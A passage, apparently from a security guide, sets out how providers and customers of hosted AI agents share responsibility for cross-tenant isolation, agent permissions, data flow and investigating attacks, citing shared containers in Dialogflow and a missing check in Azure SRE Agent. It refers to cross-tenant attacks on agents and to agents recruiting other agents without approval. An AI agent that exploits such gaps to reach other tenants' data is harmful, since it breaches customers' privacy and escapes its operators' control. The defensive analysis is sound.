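|---|---|---|
| Repair a shared runtime, cache or identity check | Change the system for everyone | Put sensitive agents in separate projects, or stop using the service |
| Set an agent's permissions | Choose safe defaults and offer narrow options | Choose the agent's data, tools and account |
| Control where data goes | Enforce rules by account on its own services | Decide which accounts and people may receive data |
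| Investigate an attack | Search records from every tenant involved | Keep and search its own prompts, tool calls and results |

Only Google could separate the agents that shared a container in Dialogflow, and only Microsoft could add the missing check to the Azure SRE Agent. Customers can ask a provider whether tenants share runtimes or caches, but they usually cannot verify the answer.

Customers and providers share responsibility for permissions, because the customer knows what an agent needs but the provider sets the defaults. A provider could withhold file access by default and also stop new agents from recruiting others until the customer allows it.

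A company can be both a provider and a customer. The firm that runs the hotel service is a provider to its hotels, so it has to filter their records, check their tokens and limit the agent's tools. It is also a customer of whoever supplies the model and the servers, and it cannot repair a fault in either. A hotel manager controls little beyond which staff may use the agent and which actions need approval.

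Neither tenant can see the other's logs, so the provider has to connect the two sides of an attack and tell the victim what happened. Customers can prepare by turning on full logging and by getting a contract that requires the provider to keep its logs for a fixed period, search them on request and report any access by another tenant.
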